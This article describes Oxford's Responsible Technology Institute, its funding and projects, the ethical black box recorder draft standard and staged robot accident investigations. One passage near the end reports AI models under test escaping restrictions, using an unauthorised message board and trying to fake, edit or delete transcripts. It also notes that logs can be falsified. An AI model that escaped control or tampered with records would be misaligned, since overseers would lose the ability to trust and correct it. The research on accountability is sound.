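# Oxford's Responsible Technology Institute and its research on AI governance

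## What the institute is and what it means by responsible innovation

The Responsible Technology Institute (RTI) is a research group in the University of Oxford's Department of Computer Science. Its members study how people can develop technology responsibly. Much of their work concerns AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and working practices that direct how people develop and use AI and hold them accountable for it. The institute's best-known product is the ethical black box, a data recorder for robots that its director, Marina Jirotka, developed with Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory.

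The Responsible Technology Institute (RTI) describes itself as "an umbrella organisation for several research projects", which makes it a looser body than the word "institute" suggests. Each project has its own funder and lead, and the lead is sometimes at another university. The projects are all about the social impact of technology, a theme broad enough to cover robot toys, quantum computers and the carbon footprint of computing. The RTI is separate from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, which is part of the Philosophy Faculty.

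### Origins and people

The institute began with seed funding from a £7 million gift to the University of Oxford from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The university's *Oxford University and Amazon Web Services create a test-bed for cloud-based research* announced the gift on 1 May 2020. The money went to the whole Mathematical, Physical and Life Sciences Division to start eight research projects and support doctoral scholarships. The announcement does not specify the institute's share. In it, Jirotka said that her team would expand its work on the ethical black box and "lay the foundations for an Institute of Responsible Technology".

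On its project page, the University of Oxford's *Responsible Technology Institute*, the department dates the institute from 1 September 2020 to 30 September 2025. The start date fits the gift. The end date probably marks the end of a funding period, because the institute did not close. Oxford appointed a co-director in October 2025, and in 2026 the institute's policy lead was organising a conference workshop in its name. (The "launch" that the institute announced in April 2022 was the launch of an animated video about itself.)

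In November 2026 the Responsible Technology Institute listed five staff, seven doctoral students and a longer list of visitors and associates. Jirotka is professor of human centred computing, a field that studies how people actually work and uses the findings to design systems. She is also co-editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Responsible Technology*, whose first volume included an editorial by Jirotka and Stahl (2020), *The need for responsible technology*. The co-director, Reuben Binns, works across computer science, law and philosophy. According to the University of Oxford's *Reuben Binns appointed Co-Director of the Responsible Technology Institute*, he spent 2018 to 2020 at the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, and has since studied how Uber's dynamic pricing affects drivers and passengers. Carolyn Ten Holter, the policy lead, has a law degree and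 wrote her doctorate on the responsible development of quantum computing. Lars Kunze, the technical lead, is a roboticist at the Oxford Robotics Institute. Fabiano Carnelos is the project manager. Pericle Salvini and Keri Grieman, who did much of the institute's work on robots, are now listed as academic visitors.

### The projects

Most of the earlier projects concerned robots and vehicles. RoboTIPS, a five-year fellowship that Jirotka holds from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder, supported work on the ethical black box and trials with staged robot accidents. The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub, a UK research programme, funded two projects, RoAD and RAILS. RoAD, now completed, studied data recorders in self-driving cars, while RAILS, which four universities announced in December 2021, deals with autonomous systems that change over years of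 use. In June 2022 the consultancy Capgemini joined the institute in a study of safety and trust in autonomous cars. That month the institute also announced Minderoo funding for a community lab on AI in a London library, with sessions planned for 2023. PARIS-DE, which Lancaster University leads with EPSRC funding and which was under way in summer 2022, investigates the carbon footprint of digital technology and aims to produce a design framework that would keep new products in line with the Paris Climate Agreement. A project on adolescent mental health, which Nottingham leads and the Medical Research Council funds, develops and evaluates digital help for young people. Jirotka's group supports the project's work on responsible innovation, and the institute was still reporting on it in November 2025. The quantum work began with researchers in an earlier national quantum hub. It continued from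 late 2022 as ResQCCom, a collaboration with the accounting and consulting firm EY, funded by Oxford's Quantum Computing and Simulation Hub. Researchers from Oxford and EY published a white paper in June 2024, and Ten Holter now works in the successor hub, QCI3. The most recent project specifically about AI is RAKE, which ran from December 2023 to November 2025 on a grant from Responsible AI UK, a national research programme.

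The Responsible Technology Institute's public activity has drifted towards quantum computing. In November 2026, four of the six latest news items on its home page were about quantum computing, one was about AI regulation (Jirotka and Grieman in a *New Statesman* supplement on whether Britain needs an AI Act) and one was about young people's mental health. The only item from 2026 was *IEEE Quantum Week 2026 workshop on Responsible Quantum In Practice*, a call for papers on subjects such as quantum standards and national policies. In March 2026 Jirotka and Ten Holter also gave a talk on governing quantum computing for BCS, the British professional body for computing.

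News items are a crude measure, though, because they reflect who organises events and who remembers to post about them. Five of the seven doctoral students work on AI or robots, on subjects ranging from explanations for passengers in self-driving cars to the security of decentralised AI, and Binns's field is machine learning and data protection. The group can fairly be described as promoting quantum computing most prominently while also doing a good deal of AI research.

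### Who pays, and what follows from it

The Responsible Technology Institute discloses the AWS seed money on its partners page and says its support now comes primarily from public funding bodies, "as well as other industry support". It names AWS, IBM, Microsoft, BT, the insurer AXA XL and the self-driving software company Oxbotica among its collaborators. It gives no amounts, and a listed company may not have paid anything. Omer Gunes, an academic visitor, separately mentions two Amazon-funded projects that he launched with Jirotka and another Oxford professor.

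AWS's stated aims in 2020 were about cloud computing. Its sales executive spoke of faster and cheaper experiments, and the announcement expressed hope for companies whose founders "think 'cloud first'". Amazon therefore had a commercial interest in which computers researchers use, but this gives it no obvious influence over what they conclude about robot accidents. Funding can still affect which subjects a group studies without changing its results, and an outsider can't check for that from a disclosure that gives no amounts.

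Public funding also gives the institute an interest to protect, and this one may matter more. EPSRC wrote the version of responsible innovation that the institute applies, and it expects the researchers it funds to respect the principles. Jirotka also co-directs ORBIT, a company that provides training in responsible innovation. These ties are not hidden and don't discredit the research on robots, but they do mean that the institute is not the best judge of whether responsible innovation works.

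### Responsible innovation and the AREA framework

Responsible innovation, or responsible research and innovation, is a family of practices meant to ensure that research benefits society and the environment. EPSRC defines it as a process that promotes science and innovation "that are socially desirable and undertaken in the public interest". The definition describes a way of working. It contains no list of forbidden technologies and no threshold of acceptable harm. EPSRC divides the process into four steps, whose initials give the AREA framework its name:

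- **Anticipate**: describe the effects a piece of research might have, intended or not. EPSRC warns against trying to predict; the point is to bring up possibilities that would otherwise go undiscussed.
- **Reflect**: examine the purposes and motives behind the work, and its assumptions and areas of ignorance.
- **Engage**: open those questions to people outside the project.
- **Act**: use the results to change the direction of the research.

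EPSRC does not want to prescribe how researchers do any of this, and accepts that detailed consideration may sometimes be "premature or even unwarranted". This looseness lets a chemist and a roboticist use the same framework. It also makes failure hard to spot, because a team can hold a workshop, change nothing and still report that it engaged.

There is little evidence that the framework changes what people build. The pilot study *The EPSRC's responsible innovation framework* set out to survey and interview EPSRC-funded researchers because so little empirical work had examined whether such training changes design. The institute's own RAKE project tried something similar at Kainos, a digital services firm of nearly 3,000 people. Responsible AI UK's *RAKE* reports that the team spent four months with the firm's delivery managers. The managers filled in a survey and attended workshops, then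 spent eight weeks using a set of prompt cards on 16 aspects of responsible innovation in their client work. They reported weekly and filled in a second survey at the end. Kainos went on to develop a method for using the cards in its product development, which is a real change in a working routine. But the firm's leadership already favoured responsible innovation, and the account includes no comparison with teams that didn't use the cards.

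### The four steps on a robot toy

In a more concrete case, the RoboTIPS team carried out an ethical risk assessment of two robot toys. Ordinary risk assessment lists a product's hazards, judges how serious each one is and proposes ways to reduce them. Ethical risk assessment follows the same procedure but uses a broader idea of harm. It follows BS 8611, a 2016 British standard for robot designers, which counts anything that threatens people's mental well-being, society or the environment as an ethical harm, and lists 20 hazards to look for.

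In *RoboTed*, Winfield and Winkle (2020) examined an invented toy, an internet-connected teddy bear with cameras for eyes, a chatbot, crawling legs and a mode that lets parents watch, listen and speak through it. They found 13 hazards and rated four high. A child might not know whether the bear or a parent was listening, so the bear should announce the change of mode and parents should speak in their own voices. Hackers might take over the cameras, so the connection needs strong encryption. The bear kept no record that could explain an accident, so it needs an ethical black box. Parents might also come to rely on the bear as a child minder, so Winfield and Winkle proposed removing the function altogether.

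*Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise on a toy that is on sale, because it is easy to delete a feature from one that isn't. Purrble, made by Sproutel, is a small plush animal that helps children to calm down. It vibrates like a racing heart, slows as the child strokes it, and finally purrs. The child imagines the toy's feelings, while its behaviour depends on a counter that gains a point for each stroke on the back and loses twenty when the toy is turned upside down.

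Winfield and colleagues expect designers to carry out such assessments within a framework like AREA. They do not sort their findings under its four steps, but the findings fit well enough to show what each step involves. To *anticipate* is to draw up the list of hazards:

| Hazard | Level | Proposed change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard battery pack injures someone when a child throws the toy | Low | Thicker fur over the pack, or a deeper position for it |
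| Children share a toy whose fur nobody can wash | Medium | Removable, washable fur |
| Toy upsets relationships at home | Low to high, by family | None yet; needs a study of its own |
| Child grows dependent and panics when the toy is lost or flat | Medium | Battery indicator; limits on playing time |
| Adults use the toy as a quick fix for deeper problems | Low to medium | Present it as one option among several |
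| Child feels responsible for the toy | Low | Keep its behaviour from seeming too needy |
| Child spends less time with people and animals | Medium | Limits on playing time; encourage other company |
| Toy takes the place of a pet | Low | Present it as one option among several |
| Toy marks its owner as having mental health problems | Medium | Care in how the makers advertise it |
| Unsustainable materials, no repair, no recycling | Medium | Better materials, replaceable parts, rechargeable battery |

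The team set the levels by judgement. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed measure of over-trust or dependency. Another group might have set different levels.

To *reflect* is to compare the list with the product's purpose. Here the assessment showed that a toy for soothing anxiety could itself become a source of anxiety, which a safety inspection would have missed. It also exposes a difficulty that the chapter does not address. Purrble's designers meant it to work without any training for child or parent, yet two of the proposed remedies depend on somebody, presumably a parent, limiting the child's time with it.

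The assessment is weakest at the *Engage* step, because some of the assessors had worked on Purrble and the chapter describes no session with children or parents. Winfield and colleagues themselves write that design teams cannot rely on their own judgement and should bring in potential users of different ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds. The assessors did come from robotics, psychology, ethics and computing, and this mix helped them to see indirect harms such as bullying. They left out hazards common to all toys, such as choking, after asking Sproutel and learning that Purrble met international safety standards.

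To *act* would mean changing the toy. The table's right-hand column lists proposals, but the chapter does not report that Sproutel adopted any. Some would raise the price, and Winfield and colleagues leave open whether a company that adopted them all could still make an adequate return.

The two assessments also judge the absence of stored data differently. The teddy bear's lack of a data log counted as a high risk, because nobody could reconstruct an accident without one. Purrble stores no data either, but its assessors counted this in its favour because it protects privacy. That seems right for a toy that can only vibrate and squeak. The choice is harder for robots that move and make decisions around people, the kind for which Winfield and Jirotka proposed the ethical black box.

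## The ethical black box: the proposal and the draft standard

Winfield and Jirotka presented their proposal at a robotics conference at the University of Surrey in July 2017. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) they argue that all robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, a device that continuously stores sensor readings and data on the robot's internal state. The name is slightly misleading. An ethical black box makes no moral judgements, and much of what it stores is as dull as battery levels. According to the University of Oxford's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots*, the team chose the word "ethical" because it thinks it irresponsible to deploy social robots without one. (A social robot is a robot designed to interact with people in ordinary settings such as homes, schools and hospitals.)

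An early version of the ethical black box fit its name more closely. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), the recorder's crucial job is to log a robot's "ethical governor", a software component that checks planned actions against ethical rules. The team's later draft standard omits the governor, so the device now suits robots without one.

### The argument

The argument is that social robots will have accidents, that nobody can explain them without data on what the robot was doing, and that it is therefore irresponsible to deploy social robots without a recorder.

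In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) defend the claim about accidents by comparing social robots with industrial ones. A factory robot works in a cage, in a space arranged for it, with trained operators, whereas a care robot works in somebody's living room, and its user may be a child or a frail person with little preparation. The possible harms are also wider-ranging, because the team counts deception, over-reliance and loss of privacy as well as injuries.

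This forecast had very little data behind it. More than 2.4 million industrial robots were in use, but when the team searched the US workplace safety regulator's records since 1984, it found only 43 accidents involving them, 29 of them fatal. For social robots there were no statistics. The team knew that a security robot had bruised a child's leg in a shopping mall only because the national press reported it. Some accidents will almost certainly happen, but their number and severity are less certain, and both affect how useful a recorder would be.

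Winfield usually states the claim about data too strongly. He writes in UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* that without a recorder, finding out what a robot was doing before an accident is "more or less impossible". But Jirotka, writing for the German research institute bidt, points out that air accident investigators don't rely on recorders alone. The team's own fictional example, in which a care robot fails to raise the alarm after an old woman's fall, supports her. The log shows that the robot kept losing its wireless connection, while the cleaner's testimony explains why its sensors were faulty: she had been wiping them with disinfectant.

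A weaker version of the claim is defensible. Witnesses cannot see which command a robot's software issued or what sensor readings it had at the time. Without a recorder, investigators depend on whatever data the manufacturer happened to keep and is willing to share.

Even so, the conclusion follows only if being able to investigate is worth the cost and the loss of privacy. That will be true of some robots but not others, such as Purrble, which is better without a log. Winfield and Jirotka proposed the black box for "all robots", and Winfield later wanted the law to require it. The 2022 draft standard covers only social robots, which is easier to defend, though it still doesn't exempt simple ones.

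Winfield and Jirotka also argue that the public is unlikely to trust robots without this kind of transparency. That is an empirical claim, and the case for using recorders in accident investigation does not depend on it.

### The recorders it copies

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris et al., 2022) traces the device to aviation. Larger aircraft began to carry flight data recorders in 1958. Early models stored navigation data and the pilots' control inputs, while modern ones store more than 1,000 parameters, including autopilot settings. Cars have a smaller equivalent, the event data recorder. The engineering association IEEE published a standard for event data recorders in 2004 and revised it in 2021.

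Aircraft and car data recorders both time-stamp every entry and sit in a case designed to survive a crash. Their memory is limited, so new data replaces the oldest. An aircraft recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's may hold as little as 30 seconds.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) attributes the value of a flight recorder to its independence from the airline. The manufacturer seals the recorder and an independent investigator opens it, so the airline controls neither step. A log that the operator keeps on its own system is more like a logbook written by the crew. It may be accurate, but outsiders have to take the operator's word for it.

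### What the draft standard contains

Winfield began coding a prototype in early 2021. He described it in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), using the example of the e-puck, a small robot with two motors and eight infrared sensors. The team later built another prototype for a robot called MIRO. Version 0.1 of the standard came out in May 2022 as a "request for comments", the name internet engineers give to their open standards. Anyone may read and use the standard for free.

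The draft specifies a software module that receives data from the robot's controller. Data must flow strictly one way, from robot to recorder, so that the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. The module stores three types of record:

- One *meta data* record identifies the robot, its manufacturer, the recorder and a responsible person, with contact details.
- One *data data* record works as a table of contents. It gives the number of stored records and the dates and times of the oldest and newest.
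- Many *robot data* records hold the robot's operating data: motor positions, sensor readings, sound clips, camera images, commands from users and the robot's replies.

The recorder stores robot data records in order. When its memory is full, it overwrites the oldest ones, as an aircraft recorder does.

The decC field, the one of most interest to an investigator, stores a four-digit code for the robot's decision and, optionally, a reason in words. Manufacturers or operators choose what the codes mean. Winfield and colleagues suggest recording movements and short-range sensor readings about every 2 seconds, camera images about every 10 seconds for a slow robot, and commands whenever somebody gives one.

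The only required fields in a robot data record are the record size, the date, the time, the robot's own clock time and a checksum (a short code calculated from the record's contents, which reveals errors). Every sensor, motor and decision field is optional, so a recorder could comply with version 0.1 and store nothing useful about an accident. Some flexibility is needed because a robot without a camera can't log images, but the draft could have required each robot to log data from whatever sensors it does have.

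### Reading a sample record

The draft includes a sample record for a simple wheeled robot that meets an obstacle:

| Entry | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| RD | This is a robot data record |
| recS 017:00000nnn | It has 17 fields; the character count is a placeholder |
| ebbD 2022:04:20 | 20 April 2022 |
| ebbT 16:40:20:000 | 16:40 and 20 seconds, by the recorder's clock |
| batL 255 | Battery level |
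| actV 001:-175.54 | Angle of the left wheel |
| actV 002:102.09 | Angle of the right wheel |
| irSe 001 to 005, and 008: 0.05 | Six infrared sensors give the same low reading |
| irSe 006:0.23 and irSe 007:0.15 | Two sensors give higher readings |
| decC 0020:obstacle detected | Decision 20, with its reason |
| wifi 1:255 | Connected, with a good signal |
| chkS CFA3569A | Checksum |

Two infrared sensors presumably picked up an object, and the robot reacted. In the comments beside the record, Winfield and colleagues explain that it was turning left to avoid an obstacle on its right. An investigator with only the record could not work that out, because it doesn't include the meaning of code 0020 or the positions of sensors 6 and 7. The wheel values fit a left turn, but they are positions, so the investigator would need the previous record to know which way each wheel was moving. A standard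 format makes the file readable, but the manufacturer still has to explain what the codes mean and where the sensors are.

The sample also breaks the draft's rules. It omits the robot's clock time, which is compulsory, and gives a signal strength of 255 in a field with room for only two digits. Elsewhere, the draft specifies a 64-bit checksum but allows it only eight hexadecimal characters, which hold 32 bits. Such errors are normal in a version 0.1 and easy to fix, but they suggest that nobody had yet used a program to check the samples against the specification.

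### How much storage it needs

The draft's example of a camera image takes up 307,200 bytes. At one image every 10 seconds, a robot stores 8,640 images a day:

8,640 × 307,200 bytes = 2,654,208,000 bytes, or about 2.65 GB a day

The draft stores images as hexadecimal text, which uses two characters for each byte, so the real figure is about 5.3 GB a day. This is probably an overestimate for most robots, because it assumes 307,200 bytes per image, the size of an uncompressed 640 × 480 greyscale image, whereas the draft specifies the compressed JPEG format. Even at that rate, a cheap 64 GB memory card would hold 12 days of images.

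Movement data takes up almost no storage space by comparison. The sample record is just over 200 characters long, so saving one every 2 seconds for a day takes roughly 10 MB.

### Problems with the design

Two seconds between records is a long time in a collision. A robot moving at half a metre per second travels a metre in that time. If it touches a person for a tenth of a second, there is a 1 in 20 chance that a record is made during the contact. Winfield and colleagues offer the interval only as a possible default, and designers may, and should, choose a shorter one. Ten records a second would take up about 190 MB a day, far less than the images. The draft could also have a knock trigger its own record, as a user's command already does.

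The draft standard also has no instruction for freezing the log after an accident. A robot that keeps running overwrites old data, and the robot in the team's fictional accident was still wandering about when the paramedics arrived.

The draft's weak protection against tampering is a more serious problem. Winfield and colleagues define the ethical black box as a system for "securely recording" data, but the draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum. This catches accidental damage, such as that caused by a faulty memory chip, but not deliberate edits, because anyone who edits a record can calculate a new checksum. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for recording AI agents, does not count a "log anyone can edit" as evidence. The manufacturer and the operator have the easiest access to the log, and they may also be the ones facing a lawsuit.

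In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) tested a system that uses logs to work out how much responsibility each machine or program bears for an incident. In simulated incidents involving several machines and programs, forged entries in unsigned logs led the system to blame an innocent party in all 450 trials. When each sender cryptographically signed its messages, the same forgeries had no effect. A signed message took up 393 bytes, which a robot could easily handle.

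Signatures don't help if an entry is false when it is first recorded. Brömme (2026), writing about AI agents in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, points out that a compromised system can suppress the real event and seal a harmless substitute. The ethical black box has the same weakness because it stores whatever the robot's controller sends it. The draft even allows the recorder to run as software alongside the robot's control system, where one-way data flow depends on programmers following a rule, with no physical barrier to enforce it. A separate sealed unit would help, but the draft doesn't cover hardware.

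Winfield and colleagues list robots that can answer the question "Why did you just do that?" among the benefits of a standard recorder. To answer, the robot's control system would have to read its own log, which they concede in a footnote would "violate the principle of the EBB's passivity". A separate program that reads the log and talks to the user, with no connection back to the controller, might avoid this problem, but they do not propose one in the draft.

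A deeper problem with the reason field is that some robots may produce no reason to log. A robot can log "Obstacle detected" because a programmer wrote a rule about obstacles, but a neural network that turns camera images directly into motor commands may produce nothing similar. Systems built on language models can write out their reasoning, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) warns that this reasoning does not always match what led to the action. Winfield and colleagues make the reason optional, which keeps the format usable but allows a log to omit what investigators most want to know. Investigators could instead feed the recorded inputs back into the same network and see what it does, but they would need every input and the exact software version. One image every 10 seconds is not enough, and the draft makes even the robot's version number optional.

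Recording also raises privacy concerns. In *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020) expected a care robot's recorder to hold video, voice recordings and data from sensors around the home. They left open how much data about people's interactions with a robot investigators need. The 2022 draft makes camera and microphone fields optional, and overwriting limits how long data is kept, but the draft has no rules on encryption, consent or access. For AI agents, Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep full logs for a limited period, put only redacted versions in incident reports and give investigators the rest on request. A similar approach could work for robots.

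Access rules would also have to specify what the log is for. Winfield and Jirotka originally presented it as a way to establish accountability and responsibility. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield and colleagues praise aviation for separating safety investigations from blame so that people speak openly. The draft adds a third use, helping designers debug and improve their robots. A company that expects its log to be used in court has a reason to record as little as possible, which version 0.1 would allow.

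### Adoption and related rules

There is no public sign that any manufacturer had adopted the draft standard by December 2026. In Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), Winfield called version 0.1 "incomplete" because it covers only the data and their format. He promised further versions, but none appears to have come out, and Oxford's account of a later parliamentary roundtable still links to the 2022 text. The team also planned an open-source library of model recorders, but there is no sign that it was publicly released. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023) mentions the draft as a recent example of an open standard.

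A related project has produced a published standard, IEEE 7001-2021, on the transparency of autonomous systems. Winfield was the standard's first-named author, and he and Jirotka had mentioned the project in their 2017 paper. The standard sets levels of transparency for different groups, including accident investigators. It predates the ethical black box draft, so it can't include the draft's data format.

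Law could do more than voluntary standards. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime and, according to Brömme, obliges companies in some cases to keep the records. Providers must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them. Lawmakers have postponed the logging obligation, which Du and Chen describe as already in force. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that the duties for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. Not every social robot will count as high-risk. Du and Chen also point out that the Act requires records without settling what makes them good evidence. A finished standard for robot recorders could fill part of that gap.

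Researchers who work on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by using software tools, have recently proposed similar records. Du and Chen cite Winfield and Jirotka and call their own record the "multi-principal, agentic-era successor" to the ethical black box, meaning that it covers many machines, programs and people at once. They have tested it only in simulation. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses the aviation name for tamper-evident records of agents that work on long tasks. A shared metaphor doesn't prove influence, and engineers had been making tamper-evident logs for decades before 2017.

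These newer designs concentrate on security, where the robot draft is weakest. Brömme describes a 2026 incident that shows why security matters, in which AI models under test at OpenAI escaped their restrictions and gained access to outside systems. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, and documented attempts to fake, edit or delete the transcripts. Winfield and colleagues designed their recorder so that it could not interfere with the robot, but a robot run by agents like these would also have to be prevented from interfering with the recorder.

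## Experiments with staged accidents, witnesses and passengers

A recorder is useful only if investigators can combine its data with what people remember and work out how an accident happened. The RoboTIPS team therefore designed an investigation method to go with the ethical black box, and tested parts of the method on volunteers between 2020 and 2024. Daniel Omeiza, a member of the institute, studied how passengers in a self-driving car react when the car explains what it is doing.

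### How the investigation method works

In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield and colleagues borrow their method from aviation, the railways and healthcare. Investigators ask what happened, why, and what changes would stop it from happening again, rather than who was to blame. Airlines and hospitals also use this method to investigate near misses, in which something relevant to safety failed but nobody was harmed. Co-author Carl Macrae, of Nottingham University Business School, is an authority on such investigations.

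To find out why an accident happened, the team uses why-because analysis, a method that Peter Ladkin and others developed. Investigators first list the facts, including "unevents", things that should have happened but didn't. They put the accident at the top of a diagram and work downwards, linking each event to its causes. They check each link with a counterfactual test, asking whether the second event would have happened without the first. If so, the first event was not a cause.

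The team's worked example is the fictional case of Rose, the old woman whose care robot failed to raise the alarm after her fall. The investigators interview Rose, the neighbour who found her, a paramedic, the cleaner and the manager of the retirement complex, and they read the robot's log. They conclude that there were two accidents. In the first, Rose climbed on a chair to reach a high cupboard and fell, and the robot had nothing to do with it. In the second, the robot failed to call for help. It could have learned of the fall in four ways, and all four failed:

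- Rose could have called out to the robot, but she was too weak for it to hear her from more than two metres away.
- The robot's own sensors could have detected the fall, but disinfectant had almost certainly damaged them.
- Sensors around the flat could have detected it, but they sent their data through a home hub, and the robot had lost its wireless connection to the hub.
- Rose's alarm bracelet could have alerted the robot, but she had forgotten to put it on, and it relied on the same hub.

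Without the connection, the robot could not have passed on the alarm even if it had detected the fall. It had asked aloud for help with the connection, but Rose probably did not understand the problem. The investigators make six recommendations, in order of priority. The robot should have a backup mobile connection, and it should report connection faults to an engineer instead of to Rose. The hub should be able to make emergency calls by landline. The robot also needs more sensitive microphones and a daily reminder about the bracelet, and the cleaner should stop using disinfectant on it.

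The disinfectant's place at the bottom of the list makes sense. By the counterfactual test, the damaged sensors did not cause the second accident, because the robot could not have called for help even with perfect sensors. But the test has a well-known weakness. If two faults are each enough to cause an accident, it rules out both, because removing either one changes nothing. Investigators have to look for such pairs separately, and why-because analysis allows a further, formal check that the list of causes is complete.

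Rose's case explains the method but can't test it, since the team invented the evidence along with the accident.

### What witnesses remember

Investigators of a real accident in someone's home would depend on witnesses who know little about robots. *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021) describes an online role-play of Rose's accident, designed to find out what such people notice. In November 2020, when the pandemic ruled out laboratory work, one researcher interviewed 22 people on Zoom, mostly for 25 to 45 minutes each. The team excluded anyone with a degree in robotics or medicine.

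The interviewer narrated the scenario as in a tabletop role-playing game, showing drawings and asking participants what they wanted to do. Each participant played Rose's 70-year-old neighbour, who finds her on the floor with the robot nearby. Whatever the neighbour asks it, the robot replies only that it needs help and can't connect to the internet. At the end, the manager of the complex, voiced by the interviewer, asked participants what they had done and seen.

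Nineteen of the 22 participants mentioned the robot unprompted when they first described the scene, and most tried to use it, for example to make an emergency call. Seven tried to diagnose or restore the connection. But when they testified only minutes later, several participants did not report that the robot had spoken to them or moved closer, even when the interviewer asked about it.

This is the project's best evidence that investigators need a recorder, because speech and movement are exactly what an ethical black box can store. The evidence is still thin. Webb and colleagues do not give a number for "several", and they did not set out to measure memory. This was a first trial of the interview method, and its main purpose was to find out whether people would play along without becoming distressed. (They did.)

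The artificial setting also probably drew attention to the robot. Only two participants tried Rose's door, while several first went home to fetch their own robot. Webb and colleagues suspect that participants knew the study was about robots and tried to give suitable answers. Real witnesses would have less reason to watch the robot, and investigators would usually reach them more than a few minutes after the event, so their testimony might well have larger gaps. The team wanted to leave a longer delay in future studies.

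### The first two staged accidents

When the laboratories reopened, the team staged Rose's accident with a real robot, a humanoid called Pepper, in a mock flat at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. All five volunteers in the April 2022 pilot were men, so the team renamed Rose as Ross. Winfield reported on his blog that the two investigators, Lars Kunze and Keri Grieman, correctly deduced the robot's part in the accident. He did not disclose their findings because the team wanted to repeat the accident with new volunteers. It did so in July, and RoboTIPS reports that two new investigators, an expert in accident investigation and an expert in robot safety, also found the right answer.

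Neither run was a hard test. Kunze and Grieman worked at the institute, and Winfield, Macrae and colleagues had already published a full solution to one version of the story. Macrae led the investigation in all three of the project's staged accidents, according to Winfield's *New paper* (2024). He knew what kind of accident to expect, although the team may have changed the details, as it did for the role-play, in which Rose had bruises that suggested a collision. The team promised a full report on the July run but does not appear to have published one.

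The second staged accident, in Oxford in June 2023, involved psychological harm. In the scenario, a young girl had become so attached to her robot dog that it caused her stress, and a software virus then changed the dog's behaviour. For ethical and practical reasons, the team staged only the investigation, not the harm to the girl. Investigators questioned witnesses, read a log and worked out why the dog had misbehaved. RoboTIPS does not explain how the team produced the log without acting out the accident.

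Salvini, Winfield and Jirotka wrote about this type of harm in a 2025 conference paper on using data recorders to investigate "psychological accidents". The RoboTIPS team presented a poster on its staged investigations at the same conference, the first held by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, in Paris. Psychological accidents are difficult to investigate with the ethical black box because, unlike a fall, they can develop slowly. A child may take months to become dependent on a toy, but a recorder that overwrites its oldest data may hold only a few days. Investigators can learn from a log that the dog began to behave differently on a certain date, but they would still have to talk to the girl and her family to learn how she felt about it.

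Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues point out in a 2024 conference paper that AI now enables robots to give detailed accounts of their own behaviour and that of the people around them, so newer robots could also give testimony. Investigators should not simply believe these accounts, because a robot's explanation of its own actions is not neutral, as Webb, Jirotka and colleagues warned in 2019 in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*.

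### The exoskeleton trial

The team had planned to stage its third accident with a self-driving vehicle but used an exoskeleton instead, a powered frame worn to make lifting easier. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes this trial in much more detail than the team gave for the other two. It took place at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory on 21 February 2024. The exoskeleton, made by Tribonix, weighs 6.2 kg, fits around the arms and helps the wearer carry up to 6 kg.

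There were six roles: Paul, who wears the exoskeleton; Mike, his co-worker and supervisor; a second supervisor; a senior manager; a paramedic; and an expert from the manufacturer. Student volunteers played the first five, and one of the paper's co-authors played the expert. The team told Paul the whole story in advance so that he would not be hurt or frightened. It told the others only about their own roles, so that they would see the accident or its aftermath for the first time. Nobody had lines to learn. The two investigators, Macrae and Jack Hughes, arrived after the performance and knew only what type of robot was involved.

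In the story, Paul and Mike work in a warehouse, where Paul lifts boxes onto high shelves. They argue and scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike accuses Paul of using the exoskeleton's strength to push him, which Paul denies. Paul then ignores his manager's advice to take a break and goes back to work without a supervisor. While he is lifting a box, the exoskeleton stops responding. The box hits him in the face, and he can't raise his hands to protect himself. When the paramedic arrives, the exoskeleton is so stiff that he cannot move Paul's arm.

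The ethical black box logged 12 values once a second. Four were sensor readings of electrical activity in the wearer's biceps and triceps, two were the control system's decisions to move the left and right elbows, and six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. On the day of the experiment, an unplanned fault prevented the recorder from capturing any data from the muscle sensors.

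Macrae and Hughes inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and then read the log. Like the investigators in Rose's case, they decided that there had been two accidents:

| | The scuffle | Paul's fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testimony | Mike said Paul pushed him; Paul denied it | Paul said the exoskeleton stopped responding |
| Log | No arm movement at the time; muscle data missing | All values dropped to zero |
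| Conclusion | Paul may not have pushed Mike | The exoskeleton lost all power |
| Confidence | Low | High |

"Low" confidence better describes what the investigators could establish about the scuffle than the "reasonable confidence" in an earlier draft of the paper, which is in Oxford's research archive. Even with the muscle data, a log with one entry a second could miss a quick shove.

The investigators made four recommendations:

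1. Co-workers should keep a minimum distance from anyone wearing the exoskeleton.
2. Workers should have to obey a senior manager who tells them to stop or to wait for a supervisor.
3. The exoskeleton needs a fail-safe so that it cannot freeze under load when the power fails.
4. It also needs an alarm that warns the wearer when the muscle sensors stop working.

The first recommendation, to keep a distance, shows why the method leaves blame aside. Distance would help whether Paul pushed Mike or Mike tripped, so the investigators could recommend it without deciding who was telling the truth. The fourth recommendation came from the real fault, which nobody had written into the story.

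### How much the trial proves

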